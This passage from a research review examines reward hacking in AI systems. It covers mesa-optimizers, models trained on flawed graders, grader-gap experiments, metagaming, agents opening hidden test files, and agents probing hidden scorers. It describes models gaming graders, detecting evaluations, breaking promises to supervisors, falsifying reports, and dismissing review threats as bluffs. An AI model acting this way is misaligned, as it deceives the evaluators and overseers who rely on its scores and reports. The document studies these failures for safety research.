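Some of that change could reflect better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop produced larger shifts only above 60% accuracy, and smaller ones at low accuracy. Context swapping did not reduce the shifts. The simulation was designed to include the influence on users, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify that influence, but not how large it would be with real users.

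These outer loops selected for behaviour in a single environment, so no learner had to work out an unfamiliar evaluator at run time. The experiments support the narrower claim that selecting among learners can undo a restriction designers have placed on the inner loop, even when the scoring stays the same.

### When does training produce a system that searches?

Chen and colleagues trained their networks to optimize. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training on other tasks would also produce an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. They call a trained system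 that searches this way a *mesa-optimizer*.

In their toy model, training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The system will face $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Building a system that can contribute $x$ bits of search at run time costs $f(x)$, and training divides the rest of the budget among the situations. The best amount of run-time search is

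$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

The last term isn't divided by $N$ because the system can direct all its search at the situation it is in. Suppose $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With one situation, the best $x$ is 0.5, and search only raises the total from 100 bits to 100.25. With ten situations, the best $x$ is 5, and the total rises from 10 bits to 12.5. With twenty, training should use all 100 bits on the ability to search, which raises the total from 5 bits to 10.

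For software that writes patches, the model's situations would be test suites with different flaws. The model is then consistent with the earlier finding that varied tasks favour learning at run time over memorising. But it assumes that no policy works in more than one situation, which would be false if a fixed exploit worked on many suites.

Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for compact programs to favour search as well, because a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory also makes search easier to implement. Penalties on running time discourage search because they favour doing the work during training. Training that improves a system in small steps may also never produce a search procedure if a partial one gives no benefit, the same problem that half-trained searchers faced in the K-loophole model.

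Hubinger and colleagues also presented the case against expecting trained models to use search. Developers of many systems use far more computation to train a model than to run it, so training can do most of the optimization in advance and leave "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". For example, a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They offered theoretical arguments instead of examples, and expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They noted that, without a precise definition of an optimizer, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

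A system that gets many scored attempts may not need internal search to exploit an evaluator. Lange and colleagues' rank formula is a heuristic that can raise an unfamiliar score without representing what the score measures. But on the first attempt there are no scores to rank, so a system that exploits a new evaluator immediately must use a fixed exploit, recognise a cue or work from an internal model of what the evaluator checks. The objection about heuristics therefore applies mainly to planning with such a model, and much less to exploitation by trial and error.

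A system that does search internally may have an objective other than the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and training would reward both equally. Similarly, a patch-writer trained on sound test suites might search for programs that sort or for programs that pass the tests. If a new suite accepts an empty list as output, a patch-writer searching for programs that pass could submit one that returns an empty list, while one searching for programs that sort would still repair the program.

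## What do language models trained on many flawed graders do with a new one?

Researchers can use language models to run something close to the patch-writer experiment on real software. A coding agent reads a task, runs commands, sees their output and submits its work to an evaluator, which researchers usually call a grader. As in meta-reinforcement learning, training credits even the first command of an episode for the final score, so it could in principle reinforce commands that only reveal how the grader works.

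### Training on varied flaws

The closest test so far is *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov. They trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding environments with exploitable graders, and never told the models that exploits existed. Some of the environments already existed, and the researchers designed others around particular flaws. In most earlier experiments of this kind, one to three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments called for more than a handful of different exploits, some of which depended on the details of the problem.

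GPT-OSS and Kimi both learned to hack in training, and would try several strategies to find one that worked. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, but the researchers never saw Kimi do so.

Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on all its tasks, but both models found one that did. This exploit did not become dominant during the run, though the researchers think it might have with longer training. As in the K-loophole model, a fixed exploit that works on most evaluators leaves little reward for searching.

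The researchers then tested the models on held-out evaluators, including ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks can't be passed honestly, and a game of chess against a strong program. The trained models tried to hack much more often than the untrained ones and succeeded more often. In one held-out environment, a model found exploits the researchers had not expected. Hacking also increased on some tasks unrelated to software.

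The increase was large where a task resembled the training tasks or the scoring was fairly obvious, but much smaller elsewhere. The models even failed in an environment similar to some of the training, where the researchers had expected them to succeed every time. In the transcripts, a model often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. Sometimes that exploit was enough, but in other cases the model had misunderstood what the grader rewarded and didn't check.

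In a maze environment, a model could have found the reward function by looking around. The few times a model did look, it gamed the reward successfully, but often it didn't look very hard. In a number-guessing environment, both models took the highest-reward action once they had found it, but they rarely explored enough to find it.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a "toolkit" of exploits and a slight drive to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward, which should have increased hacking fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. In this report's terms, the models had a repertoire of exploits and some ability to invent new ones, but little tendency to probe.

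Researchers had already seen hacking spread to new tasks in 2024, in a simpler experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded an answer a helpful and honest assistant would not give. On four held-out sets, it chose such answers 2.6 times as often as before, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. In its reasoning, it also referred more often to how the answer would be evaluated. But the exploit was always one of the listed options, so the model only had to choose it. In Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, models also had to find the exploit, and they were weakest at that.

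### Why did the models stop after one idea?

The training included a slight penalty for length, so each further attempt lowered the score. Selection is less likely to favour probing when attempts are penalised, and the penalty may have taught the models to stop early, a possibility Yudelson and Ivanov mention.

There may also have been too few kinds of flaws. In the K-loophole model with five loopholes, a system that halves the list with each test finds the right loophole after 2.4 tests on average, while one that works down the list makes an average of 2 wrong guesses. Testing does better only with seven or more loopholes. A training set that calls for "more than a handful" of exploits is near the point where working down a list does about as well as probing, and it has far fewer tasks than the thousands that Kirsch and colleagues' networks needed.

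Yudelson and Ivanov add that nearly all their environments involved software, that they may not have trained for long enough, and that they tried few settings. Kimi's training went less well than GPT-OSS's. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random text in a small fraction of episodes. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but the underlying fault may have affected earlier versions of the model too. They also suspect that the models weren't capable enough to develop a general drive for reward, since it would have earned a lot in training and they still didn't acquire it.

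These explanations predict different things. If the length penalty is responsible, the same models trained without it should keep trying longer. If the range of flaws was too narrow, adding new kinds of flaw should help, while adding more tasks with the old flaws should not. If the models weren't capable enough, a stronger model should probe more after the same training. Nobody has yet published this comparison.

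The training depended little on the models' instructions. Partway through, the researchers began emphatically telling the models never to hack. Rewards fell briefly as the models complied, then rose again, and the reasoning that the researchers read never mentioned the instruction. The models did not turn to other bad behaviour. Scores stayed near zero on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and disabling a monitor, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them both before and after training.

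### Measuring what a model does with a belief about its grader

A model may use an exploit out of habit or because it expects the grader to reward the exploit. Only the second is reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to see because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to separate reward-seeking from other motives by changing what a model believes. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought the graders would reward that.

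They used synthetic documents instead. These are invented news articles, memos and papers, written as if some fact were true, and further training on them makes a model act as if it believed the fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model responding to it, so the model can't just imitate what it reads. The experiment goes like this:

1. Pick a neutral choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a "comprehension", a more compact way of writing the same thing.
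2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The difference is the *grader gap*:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the model's code has the feature $f$ (comprehensions), $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. $G_f$ means the documents describe the grader as preferring $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means they describe the other party as preferring the opposite. A gap of 100 points means the model always follows the grader, zero means it favours neither party, and a negative gap means it favours the other party.

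The grader and the users have to prefer different things. In early trials, the documents mentioned only one party, and the models inferred that the others would share its preference. A model could then write comprehensions to please users because it had learned that the grader liked comprehensions.

Only the value of the outcome changes, as in the lever test for planning in rats, so a model with a fixed habit should keep writing code as before.

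To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this training worked less well, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

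### The gap during one training run

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies of the model saved at different points in training). The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents put two of those parties in conflict and left the grader out, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to anybody's preferences.

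The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others, and it comes from one run of one model. The measurement also depends on the model recalling the documents, which happened less often in some environments. Højmark and colleagues found that the rise was not explained by later checkpoints learning the documents better or reasoning for longer.

They also tested a choice with more at stake than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain tool, and then it needs that tool to finish the task. In some documents the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in others the preferences are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

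| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the difference therefore comes from the model becoming much more honest after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. This change is still reward-seeking, and it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on what it thinks the test rewards. A second honesty test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

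Yudelson and Ivanov also measured two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained from the same two base models they used. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points for the unmodified GPT-OSS 120b and 86 for the hacker trained from it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the unmodified model and 15 for the hacker.

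Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, because the documents never mention the exploits that the hackers had learned. Learning those exploits alone would not explain why a model prefers one way of building a list. Their interpretation appears to contradict Yudelson and Ivanov, who saw no general drive for reward in similar models. The trained versions may differ, but the tasks did too. A model could read the grader's preference in the documents and easily change its style to match, whereas in the maze environment it had to discover what earned the reward.

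The phrase "gaming the grader" covers three different things: knowing how graders usually work, basing behaviour on the expected score, and testing an unfamiliar grader until its flaw is found. The grader gap measures only the second. Because further training puts the new belief into the model's weights, a large gap doesn't show that the model can work out a grader's preferences at run time.

### Reasoning about the grader

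The written reasoning of the same o3 checkpoints is further evidence of what changed. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) takes the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story, and defines it in models as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". A model that reasons during a coding task about whether hidden tests will run afterwards is metagaming, even if it doesn't cheat.

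Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased during training, both in tests of capability and in tests of good behaviour. In the behaviour tests, the share of samples containing an explicit suspicion that this was such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no tests of that kind. The checkpoints' reasoning also covered a wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose even in an environment where reasoning length stayed about the same.

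The checkpoints' actions also changed, with later ones more often searching the environment for a grader they assumed was there. According to Højmark and colleagues, an independent evaluation in June 2026 found that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite, which is much closer to probing.

During the stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the observed rate of successful reward hacking remained very low, so the increase in metagaming probably didn't depend on the graders rewarding many exploits. Reasoning about what a grader checks can also help a model earn a score honestly, just as the patch-writer's doubled item can lead to a correct sort. In one environment where the late checkpoint often metagamed, the rate of bad behaviour ended close to its starting level.

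Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples in the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the released o3. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned better motives on that task or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

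Researchers also built a toy environment to test how strongly a checkpoint follows a hint about its reward. In one version, the user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even numbers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the grader-gap experiments, gives an example in which a late checkpoint reasons that it should choose an even number and answers 4.

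The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, and renaming the reward field didn't stop it from following them. It could decode and follow a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint after the researchers said this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

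### The objection to reading these transcripts as gaming

One critic has argued that metagaming is poorly defined. A language model receives only text, and any capable model will consider where that text came from. The boundary of the "scenario" exists in the mind of its writer, so a model has no way to detect that it is supposed to stay inside. If an artificial situation includes a block of data about rewards, guessing that the rewards matter may be a sensible interpretation of the task.

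The objection is convincing for the toy environment, where the prompt contains two conflicting requests and no ordinary purpose to settle which one counts. It is less convincing where a model brings up monitors or hidden scoring that the task never mentioned. Even there, Schoen and Nitishinskaya say metagaming does no harm in itself. They also say the models' written reasoning often doesn't reveal why a model acted badly.

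The same critic distinguishes habits that training has rewarded from the flexible pursuit of reward. Many of coding agents' annoying behaviours continue even after a user explains that nobody wants them, which looks more like habit. But the critic accepts that models adapt to their beliefs about the grader. The grader gap is better evidence of this adaptation than any transcript, because it compares what two copies of a model do and doesn't require anyone to interpret their reasoning.

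Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside a model. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So the model was using that representation to earn reward, which is a step towards having an explicit model of the evaluator. But a representation that marks an environment as exploitable could also just help the model recognise when to use an exploit it already knows.

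### Two DeepSeek models

A comparison of finished models supports the same conclusion as the o3 checkpoints, but it is weaker evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution and some shortcuts that a model might notice along the way. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

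The two models have the same architecture and the same pretraining (initial training on a large body of text). After that, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. But Thaman describes the comparison as observational, because everything after pretraining differed. V3's examples may have taught it restraint that R1-Zero never learned, in which case reinforcement learning need not have added any skill at exploiting.

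Not every model trained with reinforcement learning uses exploits at a high rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included some reinforcement learning, used none on the standard tasks.

Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. Exploit rates rose in all 13 language models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet's increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. The K-loophole model predicts such a rise when honest work earns less. But it describes what selection favours over many evaluators, and these language models had finished training, so they must already have had some tendency to turn to shortcuts when honest work became difficult.

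As in *Countdown-Code*, the exploit rates can't separate a repertoire from real probing.

### What the models had already read

Before any selection began, all these models had been pretrained on text that describes how test suites work, how programmers cheat on them and how researchers think about reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov withheld the exploits during training, but they could not remove what the models had already learned from that text. The experiments therefore can't show that selection alone creates the ability to find flaws. The networks in the early meta-reinforcement-learning experiments, by contrast, began with random weights, so their training had to build the ability to learn from reward.

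Prior knowledge affects which exploits a model learns, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model finds an exploit in 1 of every 100 episodes, it will almost certainly find it at least once in 500 episodes of training. If it finds the exploit in only 1 of every 100,000 episodes, the chance is about 0.5%. Two models could therefore go through the same selection and learn very different exploits because their earlier training data differed.

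EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on examples of exploits, then tested them on types of exploit that weren't in the examples. Mostly, the models became more reliable at finding, without being asked, exploits that they could already find when asked to look. In a few cases, a model found a type of exploit only after the training.

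*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models after telling them about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. Those models hacked consistently. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their first exploits fairly easily without such help, which suggests that pretraining had taught them enough to start with. Kimi, which had been less inclined to hack before training, was also harder to train.

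The confound most affects claims about knowledge, since pretraining is the obvious source of what a model knows about test suites. It affects the rise in the grader gap less, because all four o3 checkpoints came from the same run and shared the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning must have changed how strongly they acted on their beliefs about the grader, even if the original tendency came from pretraining text. Yudelson and Ivanov's models showed so little persistent probing of unfamiliar graders that there is not much to attribute to either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

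A better test would use invented graders whose rules and flaws no existing text describes. Researchers could train one copy of a model on many flawed graders and another on equally varied graders without flaws, then test both on a new flawed grader. They could also test an untrained copy that is told to look for flaws. If the copy trained on flawed graders found the new flaw more often than the instructed copy, and kept testing for longer, selection would have added more than a willingness to use what the model already knew. If the copy trained on graders without flaws did just as well, practice with varied graders would be enough, whether or not they had flaws.

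## Does hiding or varying the evaluator prevent gaming or train it?

Developers can try to prevent gaming by hiding an evaluator's scores or by using many different evaluators. Hiding the scores removes the feedback that probing depends on. Using many evaluators is a more doubtful defence. It stops any one exploit from working everywhere, but it is also one of the conditions under which selection favours probing.

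### One set of graders, two predictions

Suppose grader $e$ gives output $y$ the score $\hat{R}_e(y) = R(y) + b_e(y)$, where $R$ is the score the output deserves and $b_e$ is a bonus that comes from the grader's flaw. A system that has seen the history $h$ can expect

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_e(y) \mid h] = R(y) + \mathbb{E}[b_e(y) \mid h]$$

The argument for variety assumes that $h$ contains no information about which grader the system faces. For example, ten test suites might each have a different flaw. Returning an empty list scores 1 on the suite that doesn't count items and 0 on the other nine, so its expected score is 0.1. An honest repair that scores 0.6 on every suite does much better. Each of the other nine exploits also works on only one suite, so only honest work scores well on all ten.

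The argument against variety uses the same ten suites but a different $h$. If a patch-writer faces one suite for 20 attempts and sees its scores, the expected bonus from the right exploit rises from 0.1 towards 1 as it gathers evidence. In the K-loophole model, searching then earns 15.5 points and honest work earns 12, so the varied suites train the patch-writer to infer the grader. But if the developer picks a new suite at random before every attempt, the evidence is immediately out of date and searching earns only about 2 points.

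Experiments with unreliable graders give the argument for variety some indirect support. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a small language model on school maths problems. When the grader reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the model improved 99% as much as it did with an exact grader. With 30% reversed, two runs improved 61% and 83% as much. With a grader that checked only the format of answers, the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy improved only about a third as much as with the exact grader. A model can't aim for random errors, since nothing it does makes them more likely. If a model can't tell its graders apart, their independent flaws should act much like random errors.

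Training against a single grader with a fixed flaw can teach a model to exploit that flaw. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. In this kind of training, the scores normally go to the training algorithm and aren't shown to the model. Hiding scores at run time therefore doesn't prevent exploits of a fixed flaw, because the training algorithm still selects for them.

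Whether a grader gives too much credit or too little also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training models on deliberately degraded graders while an exact grader checked their answers. One degraded grader measured only recall, so it rewarded relevant citations without penalising unnecessary ones. The model trained on it began to cite more, and its score from this grader reached 0.974 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Another grader marked answers too harshly, and two models trained on it still improved, to 0.875 and 0.840. The paper concludes that training exploits excess credit for behaviour the model can already reach. A developer who wants varied graders therefore needs to worry most about errors that give too much credit.

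Those errors are hard to make independent. If none of the ten suites counts items, averaging over them doesn't reduce the bonus for an empty list. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found an exploit that worked on every task in an environment designed to prevent such exploits.

Judges differ in some of their errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained each model against a single judge, either a weaker or a stronger one, that marked answers against a checklist. A panel of other judges then marked the same answers. The weaker training judge agreed with the panel's majority 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The model trained on the weaker judge eventually got worse, while the model trained on the stronger judge kept improving. Even so, throughout training the panel rejected some of the checklist items that the stronger judge newly credited.

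The researchers used the panel to measure exploitation, not to train the models. If a developer trained against a panel, an exploit that fools each of three independent judges one time in ten would fool all three only one time in a thousand. But a fixed panel is still one evaluator, and a system with enough attempts could search for its remaining flaws.

### A robot hand that identified its surroundings

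Robotics researchers use variety for a similar purpose. A network trained in a single simulation may rely on quirks of that simulation and then fail on a real robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained networks entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, generated simulations with different conditions and made them steadily more difficult. The system could then solve a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand.

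OpenAI's researchers found that networks with memory showed "clear signs of emergent meta-learning at test time", rather than a single cautious way of handling the cube that worked tolerably well in any conditions. OpenAI explained that a network trained on endlessly varied simulations has to learn to identify the physical world it is in and adjust quickly. The hand could also make most of the required moves under disturbances it had never met in training, though it performed below its best.

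The researchers varied the simulations to stop the network from depending on any one of them, and training produced a network that inferred its conditions at run time. No single way of moving suits every cube and hand, so a network that can identify its conditions does better. An outer loop with varied graders could similarly favor software that identifies its grader.

But the hand's network can learn about friction or weight while doing its job, because every movement shows how the cube responds. A flaw in a test suite affects only the score, so a patch-writer may have to accept a lower score to find it. Physical conditions also vary by degree, so a slightly different grip will often suit a slightly heavier cube. Test suites can differ in all-or-nothing ways, such as whether they count items.

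The randomisation also did not change the goal, so the hand, like Grigsby and colleagues' walker during training, never had to work out what its evaluator rewarded. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for or against a preference for flaws.

### When an agent can see its score

Language models can gradually start to exploit a grader's flaws within a single conversation, without any training. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it with college application essays. One copy of a model gave each essay comments and marks out of ten, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 essays, and human annotators marked every version using the same criteria.

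When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. The judge and the annotators agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but the human marks for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped.

The conversation seems to have caused the problem. When another copy of GPT-3.5 marked each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its marks stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge's marks were inflated when both saw the same number, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's marks and the annotators' was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that an author and a judge with the same history misread the marking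 criteria in the same way.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that the author was testing the judge. It followed advice that led away from what human readers valued. This resembles a learned optimizer raising its score, which it can do without a theory of how the grader works. A judge that was the same model but lacked the conversation's history avoided much of the problem, so simply starting the judge afresh each time may be a useful kind of variety.

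Newer agents work with visible scores for much longer. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task, each with a planted shortcut. An agent could edit its program and check its score on a public test set any number of times until time ran out. The researchers then tested the final program on a held-out set where the shortcut didn't work.

In one task, each number to be predicted had the form

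$$y = \beta^\top x + c_u + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 features, $\beta$ is the pattern a program can legitimately learn, and $c_u$ is an offset specific to user or device $u$. The features don't predict the offset. But the same users appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can estimate a user's offset from that user's earlier results. This improves the public score but doesn't help with the new users in the held-out set. In another task, the public test set contained near-copies of the training examples. In the last task, the labels were coin flips, so a program that didn't game the test could be right only half the time.

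Two language models judged whether each final program depended on a shortcut. Averaged over both judges, 57.1% of runs did, with individual agents ranging from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6). Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. The rate also depended on the task:

| Task | Runs judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Same users in training and public data | 82.5% |
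| Near-copies of training examples | 72.5% |
| Random labels | 16.3% |

The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100 examples to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this is because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. That would fit the prediction that shortcuts become less attractive when honest work is better rewarded, but the task with repeated users didn't follow the trend.

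Half the runs included a rule against leakage, duplicates and repeated users. The rule reduced the hacking rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points.

Some of these cases are debatable, because using a person's past results is ordinary modelling if the same people will return, and prompts without the rule asked only for a higher score. These reasons don't apply to the runs in which the rule mentioned repeated users. Six of the seven agents also named the shortcut or questioned the method in most of their hacked runs.

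Agents could find most of these shortcuts by looking at the data, without probing. On the task with random labels, an agent could raise its score by reading the public labels or by repeatedly querying the scorer, which is how a known attack on machine-learning leaderboards works. Agents did this far less often, but this rate is the least certain because the judges disagreed most on this task.

Sometimes an agent can read the grader directly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the tests and a reference solution in a folder on the agent's computer, with a note explaining the folder's purpose. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with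 the general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read that folder.

A developer can forbid a known shortcut by name, but can realistically give only a general warning about a flaw that nobody has noticed. A general warning helped with GPT-5.6 Sol but did not solve the problem.

### When the score is hidden

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model had eight attempts at each task, for a total of 2,912 trials, and could work for between 4 and 18 hours. Agents could test their work on the provided cases, but a separate system that they could not inspect or query graded the final version on hidden cases.

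The researchers had language models review every trial, then checked each reported exploit by hand. They found attempted exploits in 38 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score. Eight other attempts earned some reward. The researchers reset those rewards to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points.

The low rate doesn't show how well hiding works by itself, because the researchers had also removed many of the opportunities for gaming. Before accepting a task, they told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and sometimes showed them the grader's code. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 proposed tasks that passed the automatic checks. BaitBench, by contrast, planted a shortcut in every task.

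Hacking rates can differ greatly between benchmarks, even for the same models. Roth and colleagues tested four models on two other benchmarks and found hacking on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. So we can't infer how much difference a hidden score makes from the gap between 57.1% and 1.3%.

Hiding the final cases also didn't stop agents from fitting the visible cases. Their work scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol made a set of practice programs run faster when the task was to speed up the software that runs them. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

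Cole and colleagues warn that the gap doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. The gap falls to 12 points when two tasks are excluded whose practice data deliberately came from a different setting. Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap (35 points) and the highest rate of attempted exploits (5.3%), although most of those attempts were on a single task. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training which rewards passing visible tests might explain why some agents fit them so closely.

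Agents can also probe a hidden scorer much more persistently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, many of which had impossible tasks. The agents ran shared experiments to learn about the scorer, sometimes at the risk of failing their own tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they did not take a shortcut that METR thinks would have passed.

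Honest work scores nothing on an impossible task, so a long search for a flaw may be worthwhile even if the chance of finding one is small. Sharing results makes the search easier, because all the agents learn from one agent's sacrifice. But without scores, the agents couldn't easily correct their mistaken belief. Hiding the scorer kept them from using one exploit but didn't stop them from looking for others.

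### Wrong feedback with a sound reward

A coding agent needs test results to find its own mistakes, so a developer can't hide all feedback without making honest work harder. The developer can instead show the agent some tests and reward it based on others.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models this way. A model wrote a program, saw one of the visible tests it had failed and tried again, while the reward came from hidden tests. To see how much the models relied on the visible tests, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two visible tests, making both tests wrong. They did this on 184 problems and gave each model up to eight revisions.

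Models often damaged correct programs to satisfy a wrong test. Some hard-coded the expected answer, and others reinterpreted the whole problem. The researchers used GPT-5 to count such cases, after its labels had matched their own on 47 of 50 examples:

| Model | Before training | Trained with correct feedback | Some wrong feedback added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

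Training with only correct visible tests made the problem worse, even though the reward came from sound hidden tests. Following the visible tests always helped, so nothing in training discouraged the models from relying on them. When training included some wrong visible tests, following them no longer always helped, and the models followed them more selectively. Over eight revisions, the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved rose from 47.7% to 50.5% after this training, whereas it fell from 47.0% to 41.4% after training with only correct tests.

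The researchers count all these cases as reward hacking, but a model that reinterprets a problem may do so because it takes the test to be correct. The more careful Qwen model also did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, perhaps because it now ignored some of them. The wrong tests in training had the same kind of error as those in the evaluation, so the models may have learned to distrust only tests with that kind of error.

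Even so, this is the clearest example here of variety that favours honest work. The visible tests were more reliable in some cases than in others, but the reward always depended on whether the program was right. A model that learned to spot the flaw in its feedback could use that knowledge only to write better programs.

### Repairing the grader

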